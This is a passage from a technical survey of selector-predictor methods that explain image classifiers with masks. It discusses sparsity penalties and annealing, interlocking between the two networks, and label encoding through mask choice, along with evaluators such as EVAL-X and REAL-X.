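It is less clear how much the choice of estimator affects the result. Jethani and colleagues also trained BASE-X, a version of REAL-X with joint training, which differs from INVASE mainly in using REBAR. On handwritten digits, BASE-X reached 92.8% accuracy and INVASE 93.1%. Neither Jethani and colleagues nor Vandenhirtz and Vogt compare estimators on photographs while keeping the rest of the model fixed. A relaxation is the sensible first choice for a new image model because it is simple and P2P works well with it on photographs.

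### Limiting how much is selected

The simplest limit of L2X is that it selects a fixed number of features, k. Chen and colleagues make k relaxed draws, each of which puts most of its weight on one feature, and show the predictor the features drawn. k is the same for a close-up of a duck and a duck in the distance. Some of the artificial datasets that Ellinson and colleagues use have three relevant features in half the rows and five in the other half. With k = 5, even a perfect selector would have to select two irrelevant features in half the rows.

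INVASE and REAL-X add a penalty λ to the loss for every selected feature, so the selector should keep a feature only if showing it lowers the cross-entropy by more than λ. λ is hard to choose. Ellinson and colleagues tested INVASE on a table in which two of 100 columns determined the label. They scored the selection by F1, which is 100 if it contains all the relevant features and nothing else. At λ = 1.2, the value suggested by tuning for predictive performance, INVASE's median F1 was 0. At λ = 0.6, it was 100. They also had to lower λ for REAL-X when they increased the training data from 10,000 rows to a million. On images, Jethani and colleagues try several values and keep the one that selects the fewest features while accuracy stays within 5% of that of a model trained on the full input.

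COMET and P2P instead set a cap on the selected area and apply a penalty only above it. If a is the selected share of the image and τ the cap, the penalties for a > τ are

COMET: 100 × (a − τ), P2P: 10 × −ln(1 − a).

At or below the cap, both are zero. COMET takes a to be the average value of its soft mask. P2P uses the expected area, which is the sum of each region's area times its probability. Suppose three regions cover 20%, 30% and 50% of a photograph, and the selector gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The expected area is

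0.2 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.38.

With a cap of 30%, P2P's penalty is 10 × −ln(0.62) ≈ 4.8 and COMET's formula gives 100 × 0.08 = 8.

The two penalties look similar in size but differ in slope, which is what affects training. At an area of 38%, COMET's slope is 100 and P2P's is 10/0.62 ≈ 16, so COMET pushes the area down about six times as hard. P2P's penalty also jumps from 0 to 3.6 at the cap, but this does not affect the gradient. Both slopes are steep compared with typical changes in the cross-entropy, and Vandenhirtz and Vogt note that any large weight brings the expected area close to the cap.

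The expected area, 38% of the image in this example, is also not the area of any actual mask. About 41% of draws show 20% of the image, and another 41% show 50%. After training, P2P stops drawing at random and keeps every region with a probability above 0.5, which would leave only the first region, or 20% of the image. Anyone who reports a model's sparsity should therefore measure the final masks.

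A cap lets the user set the area directly instead of searching for a suitable λ. But training does not reward the selector for using less than the cap allows, so it is hard to tell from the mask's size how much of the image the predictor needed. Zhang and colleagues, who use a cap of 10%, acknowledge that one value does not suit objects of different sizes. When they let the model set the area itself, it tended to add irrelevant background because this lowered the loss. For anyone reproducing COMET, it also matters that the loss in the paper differs from the one in the released code. Vandenhirtz and Vogt used the loss from the code because the published one performed significantly worse.

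*AIM* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues) uses late masking and a squared penalty, 6 × (a − τ)², where a is the mask's area and τ is the target area. The penalty also applies when the mask is too small. For an area of 38% and a target of 30%, it is about 0.04. It becomes large only when the area is far from the target, so the starting point is important.

### Tightening the limit during training

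A sparsity penalty that is strong from the start can train the selector to hide useful regions. Suppose showing the duck's head lowers the cross-entropy by only 0.01 in the first epoch, when the predictor is untrained, but would lower it by 0.6 once the predictor had learned to recognize bills. A penalty of 0.05 for showing the head is larger than the first reduction and much smaller than the second. If the penalty applies from the first epoch, the selector learns to hide the head. The predictor then rarely receives a head as input and doesn't learn to use it, so the reduction stays near 0.01 and the selector keeps hiding the head.

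Annealing avoids this by starting with little or no pressure and increasing it gradually. Hide&Seek raises the weight of its penalty quadratically over T epochs:

λ_t = (t/T)² λ_max.

Halfway through training, the weight is a quarter of its maximum, and after a tenth of the epochs it is only 1%. Ellinson and colleagues also tried other exponents, with these average results over six artificial datasets:

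| Exponent | Relevant features found | Share of selection that was irrelevant | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 5% | 44 |
| 1 | 78% | 3% | 83 |
| 2 | 98% | 2% | 97 |
| 5 | 99% | 7% | 95 |

With an exponent of 0.5, the weight rises fastest at the beginning. The selector then missed most of the relevant features but selected few irrelevant ones, as we would expect if a high early weight hides features before the predictor can use them. With an exponent of 5, the weight is high only briefly, so more irrelevant features remain.

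The experiment does not fully separate the effect of early pressure from that of total pressure, because a larger exponent also lowers the average weight over training. The average is two thirds of the maximum with an exponent of 0.5 and one third with an exponent of 2. Ellinson and colleagues tried other maximum weights on one dataset and still found that an exponent of 2 worked best once the maximum was high enough to produce sparse masks. All of these datasets were tables with 11 columns, so the best exponent for photographs may be different.

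AIM keeps the weight of the penalty constant and changes the target. The target starts at 100% of the feature map, falls every epoch until it reaches 35% or 25%, and then stays there. If the target were 35% from the start, a mask that shows everything would have a penalty of 6 × 0.65² ≈ 2.5. This would dominate the training, because guessing between two classes gives a cross-entropy of only 0.69. If the target fell from 100% to 35% in 20 equal steps, a mask one step behind would have a penalty of about 0.006.

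Alshami and colleagues report that this improves the masks and stabilises training. They use it only for datasets with misleading backgrounds, because on other datasets their masks became sparse without a penalty. That seems unusual, since they note that two earlier methods with Gumbel-softmax masks tended to keep everything visible unless a loss term prevented it. The length of the annealing period is one more setting to tune.

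P2P gradually changes the weight of its sparsity penalty as well as the temperature. Vandenhirtz and Vogt say this prevents degenerate selection, but they do not report results without it.

### A separate limit for each image

A fixed cap limits the selector to the same share of every photograph, easy or hard. P2P can choose a cap for each image after training. During training, the program draws a random cap between 5% and 100% for each image and gives it to the model as an extra input, so the selector learns to produce a mask for any cap in that range.

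At test time, the program starts with a low cap and raises it in steps until the predictor gives some class a probability of at least δ. For a photograph of a duck, the highest probability might be 0.6 at a cap of 5%, 0.85 at 10% and 0.995 at 15%. With δ = 0.99, the program stops at 15% and outputs the prediction and mask from that step. It does not fix the class in advance, because if it classified the whole image first and then looked for a mask that supported the answer, the prediction would no longer come from the selected regions alone.

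The choice of δ trades accuracy against area:

| Required confidence δ | ImageNet-9 accuracy | ImageNet-9 area kept | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet area kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 87.1% | 15% | 68.7% | 48% |
| 0.90 | 91.0% | 19% | 69.8% | 57% |
| 0.95 | 92.8% | 22% | 70.1% | 63% |
| 0.99 | 94.4% | 30% | 70.2% | 73% |

On ImageNet-9, doubling the selected area adds about seven points of accuracy. On the full ImageNet, going from 48% to 73% of the image adds only 1.5 points, too little to justify the extra area if the masks are meant to explain the predictions. Vandenhirtz and Vogt also tested a single cap for all images, set to the adaptive version's average area, and accuracy was lower.

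This method depends on calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 99% of the predictions it makes with 0.99 confidence should be correct. With δ = 0.99, P2P was right on 94.4% of ImageNet-9 images. Either the predictor is overconfident, or some images never reach 0.99 even at the highest cap. Vandenhirtz and Vogt report neither the calibration error nor the number of such images, so their results do not show which explanation is right.

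Stopping at the first confident answer can make calibration worse. It would do no harm if each confidence were the exact probability given everything shown so far, but a trained network's confidence contains errors, and the rule is more likely to stop at caps where the confidence is too high. Suppose the true probability is 0.9 throughout, and at each cap there is a 10% chance that the network's confidence wrongly rises to 0.99 or more. If these errors were independent, the chance of at least one in ten caps would be 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Real errors at neighbouring caps are probably similar, which would make the effect smaller. An overconfident mistake can also come with a small mask, which makes it look like an easy case. The safest approach is to run the full stopping procedure on held-out images, check how often the predictions that reached δ are right, and adjust δ if necessary.

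The procedure also adds computation to each prediction, because the cap is an input to the model and every new cap requires another pass through both the selector and the predictor. If the cap rises in steps of five percentage points, an image that stops at 30% takes six passes through both networks, and one that never reaches δ takes twenty. Processing all the caps in parallel can save time, but then every image takes the full twenty passes. Vandenhirtz and Vogt give no running times. A model with a fixed cap needs only one pass through each network, so the adaptive version makes most sense where the amount of relevant content varies widely and a slower prediction is acceptable.

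## When both networks settle on the wrong region (interlocking)

Joint training can settle on a poor region early and never leave it. Suppose the selector's random starting weights make it show the pond in most photographs and the head in only a few. The predictor learns to use the water and is trained on few heads. When the program draws a mask that shows a head, the predictor makes a large error, so the next update lowers the probability of selecting the head. The predictor is then trained on even fewer heads. Eventually the selector always shows the pond, although a predictor trained on heads would have made fewer mistakes.

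*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* describes this trap as a game. The selector chooses which of two regions to show, the predictor chooses which one to fit, and both receive the same payoff, the negative of the loss. With the head and the pond in place of the paper's two sentences, its example payoffs are:

| | Predictor fits the head | Predictor fits the pond |
|---|---|---|
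| Selector shows the head | −1 | −10 |
| Selector shows the pond | −20 | −2 |

The best payoff is −1, but the outcome with a payoff of −2 is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither network can improve the payoff by changing its choice alone. Switching only the selector to the head lowers the payoff to −10, and switching only the predictor lowers it to −20. Both networks would have to switch to reach −1, but training does not search for joint changes, because each network's gradient is computed with the other network held fixed.

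### Why the loss has two low ends

A real selector assigns probabilities to the regions. Let p be the probability that it shows the head. A fixed predictor with loss a on heads and loss b on ponds has an average loss of pa + (1 − p)b, which is a straight line in p. Every possible predictor has its own line. If we retrain the predictor as well as possible for each p, the resulting loss L*(p) is the height of the lowest line at p.

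The lowest of many straight lines always forms a concave curve, one that never sags below a straight line drawn between two of its points. To see why, take the predictor that is best at p = 0.5. Its loss there is the average of its losses at 0.3 and 0.7. Other predictors may do better at 0.3 or at 0.7, so L*(0.3) and L*(0.7) can only be lower than this predictor's losses or equal to them. L*(0.5) is therefore at least the average of L*(0.3) and L*(0.7). The same argument works for any two selection policies π₁ and π₂, mixed in proportions β and 1 − β:

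L*(βπ₁ + (1 − β)π₂) ≥ βL*(π₁) + (1 − β)L*(π₂).

A concave curve has its low points at the ends, here p = 0 and p = 1, and gradient descent reaches whichever is downhill from the starting point. The theorem covers a selector that picks one region from a list. If the selector instead has a separate probability for each of 100 superpixels, the loss is linear in each probability when the others are fixed, so the argument applies to one region at a time.

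Zhang and colleagues measured the four losses for photographs, using ImageNet-9 and a ResNet-18 as the predictor:

| | Predictor fits the foreground | Predictor fits the background |
|---|---|---|
| Selector shows the foreground | 0.0027 | 0.0298 |
| Selector shows the background | 0.0320 | 0.0080 |

Suppose the predictor is always the better of these two, and the selector shows the foreground with probability p. The two lines are

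0.0027p + 0.0320(1 − p) and 0.0298p + 0.0080(1 − p).

The two predictors' losses are equal, at about 0.018, when p = 0.0240/0.0511 ≈ 0.47. Above 47%, the foreground predictor is better, and showing more foreground lowers the loss until it reaches 0.0027. Below 47%, the background predictor is better and showing more foreground raises the loss, so training pushes p towards 0 and the loss towards 0.0080. A selector that starts at 50% is only three percentage points above this threshold.

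The losses are surprisingly low. Guessing evenly among nine classes gives a loss of ln 9 ≈ 2.2, so even 0.0320 would mean that a network trained on objects made near-perfect predictions when given only backgrounds. Zhang and colleagues may have divided the losses by a constant such as the batch size, which would not change the 47%. A predictor also cannot learn to classify unfamiliar images from noise, which is how they describe the background. So the background or the outline of the missing object carries information about the class, unless these are losses on training images that the predictor had memorised.

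The calculation also exaggerates the trap, because it allows only two specialised predictors. A single predictor that matched each specialist on its own region would have a loss of 0.0027p + 0.0080(1 − p), and raising p would always lower it. This loss is a straight line, which counts as concave, so the theorem allows bad corners but doesn't guarantee them. However, the predictor learns to handle both regions only if it trains on enough foregrounds. At p = 1%, it gets the foreground for only one image in a hundred, and the selector may stop choosing the foreground before the predictor has learned to use it. Whether a real model falls into the trap therefore depends partly on how fast each network learns.

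### Signs during training

An early sign of interlocking is that the selector settles on a region in the first few epochs, before the predictor has learned the task. In the beer-review experiments of *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, a plain two-network model was meant to select the evidence for the palate rating (how the beer feels in the mouth). For the first seven epochs, it instead selected the reviewer's overall verdict in more than 20% of the reviews.

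Another sign is that runs differing only in their random seed give very different results, since a small imbalance at the start can decide which outcome a run reaches. Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, trained vision transformers of three sizes with ten seeds each. The selector and the predictor had the same design, and the target was to show 15% of the image's 196 patches. The table gives the mean accuracy and its standard deviation. For CIFAR-100, the experiment used the 20 broad classes.

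| Dataset | Network | Whole image | Joint training | Joint training with a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-Base | 98.4% ± 0.2 | 96.4% ± 0.9 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-Small | 98.1% ± 0.1 | 88.9% ± 1.9 | 96.8% ± 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-Tiny | 96.8% ± 0.2 | 79.7% ± 5.4 | 93.6% ± 0.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-Base | 94.7% ± 0.4 | 83.0% ± 2.8 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-Small | 94.4% ± 0.4 | 77.9% ± 2.8 | 84.5% ± 1.5 |
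| CIFAR-100 | ViT-Tiny | 90.3% ± 0.3 | 64.5% ± 0.5 | 77.7% ± 0.7 |

On CIFAR-10, joint training lowered ViT-Tiny's accuracy by 17 points and raised the standard deviation from 0.2 to 5.4. Seeing only 15% of the image explains only a small part of the drop, because ViT-Tiny reached 93.6% with the same share of patches when a larger region-selecting model was its teacher. The rest came from training, unless the teacher's masks themselves revealed the class. Similar results across runs don't show that training succeeded. On CIFAR-100, ViT-Tiny's ten runs were within about a point of each other, and all were far below the accuracy on whole images.

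A jointly trained model should also be at least as accurate as one with a fixed predictor, because its predictor can adapt to the masks. But when Zhang and colleagues removed COMET's third network and trained the other two jointly, the result was less accurate than a selector trained against a fixed predictor.

Accuracy can stay fairly high even when the selection is completely wrong. In one of the beer-review experiments, the plain model selected the first sentence of every review, which almost never mentioned the palate, and was still 75.6% accurate, compared with 83.8% under normal training. A more direct check is to train a fresh predictor on a different region of the same size, such as the annotated object or the masks from another seed. If its loss on held-out images is lower, the original model has settled on a worse region than it could have. This takes one extra training run per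 region, and a low loss can also mean that the masks encode the label.

### Starting with a better predictor

The simplest precaution is to train the predictor on whole images first, so that it can already use heads when the selector makes its first choices. This helps only at the start, because during joint training the predictor adapts to the regions the selector chooses and can get worse at using others. Freezing the predictor prevents interlocking, but then it has to classify masked images after training only on whole ones. REAL-X instead trains its predictor separately on randomly masked images. Zhang and colleagues object that random masks still differ from the selector's, which lowers accuracy. COMET therefore keeps joint training and uses a frozen third network to check the hidden part of the image.

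Training with a teacher is more specific in Dai and Goebel's experiment. The smaller model trains on the usual loss and also learns to match the teacher's probability of selecting each patch and its probability for each class. It therefore doesn't have to find a good region and learn to use it at the same time. But the teacher comes from ordinary joint training and may itself have settled on the wrong region, in which case the smaller model learns the same mistake. Dai and Goebel used one run of ViT-Base as the teacher for each of the two datasets, and both runs were more accurate than average. They did not compare the masks with annotated objects, so their results show an improvement only in accuracy.

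Starting from a network with general pretraining, as Dai and Goebel did for every model, is not enough to prevent interlocking, and in text it can make the selection worse. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (Yuan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared a small recurrent network with BERT, a large pretrained transformer, on the aroma ratings of beer reviews. With BERT, the F1 score of the selected words fell from 41.8 to 32.0 for the plain two-network design, and from 50.2 to 39.5 for a design with a shared encoder. In 12% of the test reviews, the plain design with BERT predicted the right label even though its selection contained at most a fifth of the annotated evidence and at least half of the selection was punctuation, articles and similar words.

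Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the way each layer of a transformer mixes information between words, which makes the final representations so alike that the selector can hardly distinguish evidence from filler. They measured the total variance between the word representations in a sentence and found that it was much lower after the last layer than in other layers. Vision transformers mix information between patches in the same way, but these experiments used only text. In Dai and Goebel's image experiments, the largest network lost the least accuracy. This is compatible with the text results because a powerful predictor can be accurate even when the selection is poor.

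To address interlocking, Yuan and colleagues propose using the earlier layers of one pretrained model as the selector and the later layers as the predictor. Their method's F1 scores were up to 17 points higher than those of earlier methods with pretrained models. An image version that passed the earlier layers' features to the predictor would be a form of late masking and would leak information in the same way.

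### A2R and its second predictor

*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* proposes A2R (attention-to-rationale), which changes the shape of the loss by adding a second predictor that receives the whole input, weighted by soft attention. With weights of 0.2 for the head and 0.8 for the pond, this predictor receives some information from both regions in every image. It therefore keeps training on the head, which a predictor with binary masks might rarely receive.

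A binary selector averages the losses from separate masked inputs, whereas attention averages the inputs before the predictor computes a loss. Averaging the inputs first can make the loss convex in the attention weights, like a bowl with a single lowest point. The paper proves convexity under conditions on the loss and the predictor that are hard to verify. It also proves convexity for a predictor that fits the data perfectly, provided that no two words have vectors pointing in the same direction. Image patches can break this condition, because a plain white patch dimmed by half is identical to a plain grey one, so their pixel values point in the same direction.

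The bottom of the bowl is usually somewhere in the middle, because two regions contain more information than one, and it may put more weight on the pond than on the head. A2R therefore ties the two predictors together:

- The selector's attention weights also serve as its selection scores, and the binary mask keeps the highest-scoring parts.
- The binary predictor minimises its own loss plus λ times the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart the two predictors' outputs are.
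- The selector and the attention predictor minimise the attention predictor's loss plus the same divergence term. The binary predictor's own loss sends no gradient to the selector.

After training, the program discards the attention predictor, so the final predictions use only the selected parts.

The experiments that test A2R induce interlocking deliberately. The binary predictor trains on only the first sentence of each beer review before joint training starts. The first sentence is usually about the beer's appearance and contains the annotated evidence for aroma or palate in at most 0.5% of the test reviews. The table gives the F1 of the selected words and, in brackets, how often the model chose the first sentence.

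| Rating and epochs of misleading training | Plain model | A2R |
|---|---|---|
| Aroma, 10 | 61.5 (14.5%) | 69.2 (10.4%) |
| Aroma, 15 | 49.3 (31.2%) | 51.7 (35.7%) |
| Aroma, 20 | 11.0 (80.5%) | 46.3 (41.5%) |
| Palate, 10 | 5.5 (63.9%) | 45.5 (27.5%) |
| Palate, 15 | 1.3 (83.1%) | 27.7 (58.0%) |
| Palate, 20 | 0.6 (100%) | 0.6 (97.0%) |

A2R often escapes interlocking where the plain model does not, but it fails completely in the last case. Setting λ to 0, so that only the attention predictor guides the selector, gave an F1 of 2.2, so convexity is evidently not enough to escape. The paper suggests that the cause is saturation, where a network has become so confident that its gradients are close to zero.

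Without a deliberate trap, A2R raised F1 from 65.9 to 70.0 for aroma and from 51.0 to 58.0 for palate. For appearance, where the plain model showed no severe interlocking, the two models scored almost the same. Any λ from 0.1 to 2 worked reasonably well. Raising λ gradually from 0 to 1 over the first ten epochs should have given the selector more freedom at the start, but it gave slightly worse results in almost every setting.

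A later comparison did not reproduce these gains. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, ran A2R on abstracts from invasion biology. Its classification F1 was 65.4, compared with 75.3 for the plain two-network design, and its selections matched the annotated evidence no better. On film reviews, where A2R had been well ahead in the original experiments, the plain design's selections agreed better with the annotations. The studies all used text, but their networks and measures differed, so A2R's advantage may depend on the implementation.

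### Learning rates and shared encoders

If the trap depends on how fast each network learns, changing the speeds should help. In *Decoupled Rationalization with Asymmetric Learning Rates*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) give the selector and predictor different learning rates. They connect this to the predictor's Lipschitz constant, which limits how much its output can change when the input changes slightly. Two patches of plain water, one from a duck photograph and one from a goose photograph, look nearly the same. A predictor with a low constant has to give them nearly the same output, so it cannot reduce its loss by memorising tiny differences. A low constant would not help if the ducks were on water and the geese on grass, because those backgrounds are different. On text, results are usually better when the predictor learns more slowly than the selector. The best results come at about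 a fifth of the selector's rate, but the right ratio takes some tuning.

A shared encoder avoids this tuning by using the same weights for most of both networks, so that neither can get far ahead of the other in training. It can be used with binary masks on images if the predictor processes the masked image separately, sharing the selector's weights but not its features. When Yuan and colleagues tested it with recurrent networks, it raised F1 from 41.8 to 50.2. Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024), in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, found that a shared encoder recovers poorly from a bad start. They first trained the selector for ten epochs to select or skip the first word according to the class label, then trained both networks jointly on social media posts. Compared with a normal start, F1 for the selected words fell from 31.2 to 7.2, while classification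 F1 fell only from 72.1 to 71.0. Encoding may explain the high classification F1, because the predictor can infer the class from whether the first word is visible. These studies report no image results for either remedy.

### Training the predictor separately

Ruggeri and Signorelli argue that most remedies make interlocking less likely without removing its cause. Their method, GenSPP, trains a new predictor from scratch for every selector it considers, so no selector is judged using a predictor that has adapted to another selector's regions. It starts with a population of random selectors, freezes each one, trains a predictor on its selections, and scores the pair on accuracy and on the selection. It then creates new selectors by combining the weights of high-scoring ones and adding random changes.

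Retraining does not make the loss convex. In the ImageNet-9 example, small steps from a selector that shows the foreground 40% of the time would still lead to the background, so GenSPP has to make large jumps between selectors and compare the two ends directly. On the social media posts, it reached an F1 of 42.6 for the selected words, compared with 36.2 for the best of four other methods, and it varied less between seeds. It did almost as well in the test with a bad start, but only one selector in that test's initial population had the misleading training. Removing interlocking does not prevent encoding. GenSPP also learned to select nothing in posts without hate speech, so an empty selection reveals the class.

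Ruggeri and Signorelli tested only text, and a run took about 78 minutes, compared with 4 for the other methods, even though the networks were small and the posts had at most 30 words. Photographs would take much longer. At the 67 seconds per epoch that Zhang and colleagues measured for a plain classifier, training one predictor for 200 epochs takes 3.7 hours. A hundred generations of ten new selectors, each with its own predictor, would take about five months on the same hardware if the predictors were trained one at a time.

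Brinner and Zarrieß avoid interlocking by never training the classifier on selections. Their single network reads the whole text and outputs the class probabilities and a soft mask for each class. During training, they feed two altered copies of the text back into the network, one that keeps the words the mask selects and one that removes them. They adjust the masks so that the network recognises the class in the first copy but not in the second. These passes train only the masks, and the network learns to classify from the unaltered text alone.

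On the biology abstracts, this network's classification F1 was 77.7, about the same as an ordinary classifier's 77.6, and its masks matched the annotated evidence much better than those of the two-network models. Brinner and Zarrieß suggest that the method could work for images but did not test it. The method also gives up the main benefit of a region-selecting classifier, because it predicts from the whole input. Regions that the mask hides can still influence the class directly, so the mask is again only an estimate of what mattered.

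## When the mask itself carries the label (encoding)

In encoding, the selector infers the class from the whole image and conveys it to the predictor through its choice of which parts to show. The content of those parts can then be almost irrelevant to the prediction. In interlocking, by contrast, the predictor still classifies from the content of the region it receives.

Jethani and colleagues found an extreme case when they trained L2X on MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. They tried masks that showed between 1 and 200 pixels and, following their usual rule, chose the smallest with nearly full accuracy, which showed only one pixel. L2X still classified 96.0% of the digits correctly, compared with 97.8% for a model trained on full images. One pixel's position can distinguish ten digits even though its brightness cannot. If the selector always shows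 one particular pixel for a 3 and another for a 7, the predictor only has to learn which position goes with which digit. A developer who used this ordinary tuning rule to get small masks and good accuracy could end up with the same model by accident.

### How much a mask can transmit

Choosing one of 784 pixels can transmit log₂ 784 ≈ 9.6 bits, while identifying one of ten digits takes only log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3. L2X sets hidden pixels to zero, so a visible black pixel looks hidden and L2X cannot use every position, but the strokes of a digit cover far more than ten pixels. Larger units leave fewer positions to choose from, but most masks show several units, which makes many more masks possible. The table gives the most bits a mask can transmit if the predictor can tell which parts are hidden, as it can with a constant fill.

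| Units | One unit visible | Up to a fifth of the units visible |
|---|---|---|
| 784 pixels | 9.6 bits | 560 bits |
| 196 squares (14 × 14) | 7.6 bits | 138 bits |
| 49 squares (7 × 7) | 5.6 bits | 31 bits |
| 9 squares (3 × 3) | 3.2 bits | 3.3 bits |

On the coarsest grid, the nine positions and the empty mask give ten possible masks, one for each digit. Identifying one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes takes 10 bits, and masks that show up to nine of 49 squares can carry three times as many. Telling ducks from geese takes only one bit, so any two different masks are enough. Coarser regions reduce how much information a mask can carry, but the selector can still encode something about the label unless only one mask is possible. Superpixel borders differ from image to image, but the selector can still use the position of the visible area as a code.

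A selector can also encode the label in ways other than position. *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models* (Holvoet, 2025) lists codes that Jacovi and Goldberg described for text, such as the number of selected words, or selecting full stops for one class and commas for the other. An image selector could likewise vary the size of the visible area, or show bright sky for ducks and dark sky for geese.

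A code can also be mixed with real evidence. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) gives an example with two independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, where the label is their sum. Working out the sum from the values alone requires both of them. But suppose the selector shows the first feature when both are 1, the second when exactly one of them is 1, and nothing when both are 0. The predictor can distinguish these cases by which feature is shown, if any, so it is always right, although it receives only 0.75 features on average.

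### Why joint training rewards encoding

Jethani and colleagues proved that the joint training objective favours such codes. Their first lemma assumes that the image fully determines the label, that there are at least as many features as classes, and that the penalty rises with each extra feature selected. Under these assumptions, the best possible selector shows at most one feature per image.

The proof constructs the code by assigning one feature to each class. The selector computes the class and shows only that class's feature, and the predictor looks up the class from the feature's position. The cross-entropy is zero, the lowest possible value. A mask with more features can at best match this cross-entropy and has a higher penalty, so it cannot be optimal.

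In the ducks and geese example, showing the head gave a loss of 0.20. Suppose the selector instead shows the top left square for every duck and nothing for every goose. If the whole photograph justifies 95% confidence, the cross-entropy is 0.05. The penalty for a single square is 0.01, so the loss is about 0.06 for a duck and 0.05 for a goose. Both are less than a third of the loss for showing the head.

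Real labels are rarely certain, but a further lemma shows that the code can also transmit probabilities. With 49 squares, there are 1 + 49 + 1,176 = 1,226 masks that show at most two squares, enough to encode the probability of "duck" in steps of less than a tenth of a percentage point.

The second lemma concerns control flow features, which is Jethani and colleagues' term for features that only determine which other features matter. Their example is predicting mortality in patients with chest pain. If troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, the doctor should look at cardiac imaging, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A jointly trained selector can show the predictor cardiac imaging for the first group and the X-ray for the second. The predictor can then infer the troponin result from which of the two it receives, so troponin affects every prediction without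 appearing in any explanation.

The lemma assumes that the label comes from a decision tree whose branches end in different sets of features. The proof compares a selector that shows only the final set with one that also shows the features that led to it. Both allow equally good predictions, because the final set identifies the branch, but the selector that shows only the final set has a lower penalty. In bird photographs, distance might determine the branch, if the bill matters in close-ups and the silhouette in distant shots. Jethani and colleagues tested this second problem only on tabular data.

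Both lemmas describe the best possible networks, which training may not reach. For example, INVASE's masks on MNIST are nearly identical, so they can encode little information about the label.

### An evaluator trained on random masks

Accuracy cannot reveal encoding, because a model that encodes well is accurate. Training a fresh classifier on the selector's masks doesn't help either, since it would learn the same code. Jethani and colleagues therefore built an evaluator, EVAL-X, which never trains on the selector's masks. For each training image, the program draws a random mask r that shows each feature with probability 0.5, and the evaluator e maximises

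E_(x,y) E_r [ log e_y(r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ q) ].

A given pixel is now visible equally often for a 3 and for a 7, so its being visible reveals nothing about the digit.

The proof that this works assumes that the random mask is independent of the image and the label. The objective is then an average with one term for each possible set of visible features. The fill shows which features are visible, so the evaluator can predict separately for each set. Each term is highest when the evaluator outputs the true class probabilities given the values of the visible features, so a perfectly trained evaluator measures what those values reveal about the label.

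Jethani and colleagues compared a real evaluator with separate models, one trained for each of the 2,048 possible sets of columns in artificial 11-column tables. They measured AUROC, the chance that a model gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. The evaluator underestimated AUROC by at most 0.027, and the same selector ranked first whether they used the evaluator or the separate models. This check is impossible for a 784-pixel image because it would require 2^784 models.

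### REAL-X

REAL-X uses the same idea to train the model itself. Its predictor learns only from random masks, while its selector learns to choose small masks that make this predictor accurate. If the selector shows the top left square for every duck, the predictor uses only what is in the square, so encoding the label in the square's position does not improve accuracy.

The predictor's loss does not involve the selector, so training the predictor to convergence first is equivalent to alternating between training the predictor and training the selector, as *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) points out. In Jethani and colleagues' tests on tabular data, the training order changed the evaluator's AUROC by at most 0.004.

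The table compares accuracy on MNIST under each model's own predictor and under the evaluator.

| Model | Own predictor | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| L2X (one pixel) | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The most informative comparison is between REAL-X and its jointly trained version, BASE-X, which selected few or no pixels for some 1s and 7s. However, the penalty weight was tuned to 10 for BASE-X and 5 for REAL-X, so REAL-X may have scored better partly because it selected more pixels.

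REAL-X also loses seven points under the evaluator, even though its predictor was trained in the same way. Its selector probably learned to exploit errors that its predictor makes and the evaluator does not.

For a more realistic test, Jethani and colleagues took 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of them showing cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), and had the selectors choose superpixels instead of single pixels. A model trained on full images was 78.0% accurate, and all four region-selecting models reached at least 73%. Under the evaluator, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% and BASE-X's from 74.3% to 51.7%, while INVASE scored 52.3%. With 300 test images, these three results are hardly distinguishable from guessing. REAL-X scored highest of the four. Choosing superpixels did not prevent encoding, as we would expect with two classes.

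Two radiologists then ranked the models on 50 of the X-rays by whether the visible parts were sufficient to diagnose cardiomegaly. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, followed by BASE-X with 2.29, INVASE with 2.85 and L2X with 3.57. REAL-X typically showed the edges of the heart, which doctors use to judge its size. The ranking does not control for mask size, and a larger visible area is more likely to look sufficient. It also measures only whether the selections make medical sense, while the evidence against encoding comes from the evaluator.

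On the artificial tables, one column determines which of the others matter. REAL-X selected this column in every row, while L2X selected it in 24–62% of rows, INVASE in 38–47% and BASE-X in 25–35%. The other methods' own accuracy did not reveal this failure, since INVASE and BASE-X were slightly more accurate than REAL-X on two of the three tables.

### The cost of random masks

A predictor trained on random masks rarely receives masks like the selector's. With 49 squares, a random mask shows 24 or 25 on average. It shows nine or fewer, as in the duck example, about once in 216,000 draws. Jethani and colleagues trained on 5,000 X-rays for 50 epochs, or 250,000 masks. With this grid, the predictor would receive about one mask that small during training.

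Ellinson and colleagues suggest that this mismatch is why REAL-X quickly lost accuracy on tables when they increased the sparsity penalty. It predicted best when it had the most features. REAL-X also selected more irrelevant features than INVASE and BASE-X. On one of the tables used by Jethani and colleagues, irrelevant features made up 10.7% of its selection, compared with 1.3% for the other two.

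The proof for the evaluator works for any random masks that are independent of the image and the label, as long as every set the selector might choose has some chance of being drawn, so the probability need not be 0.5. A designer can therefore use random masks that resemble the selector's in size and shape. The simplest version first draws the share of the image to show, for example between 5% and 50%, and then draws a mask of that size.

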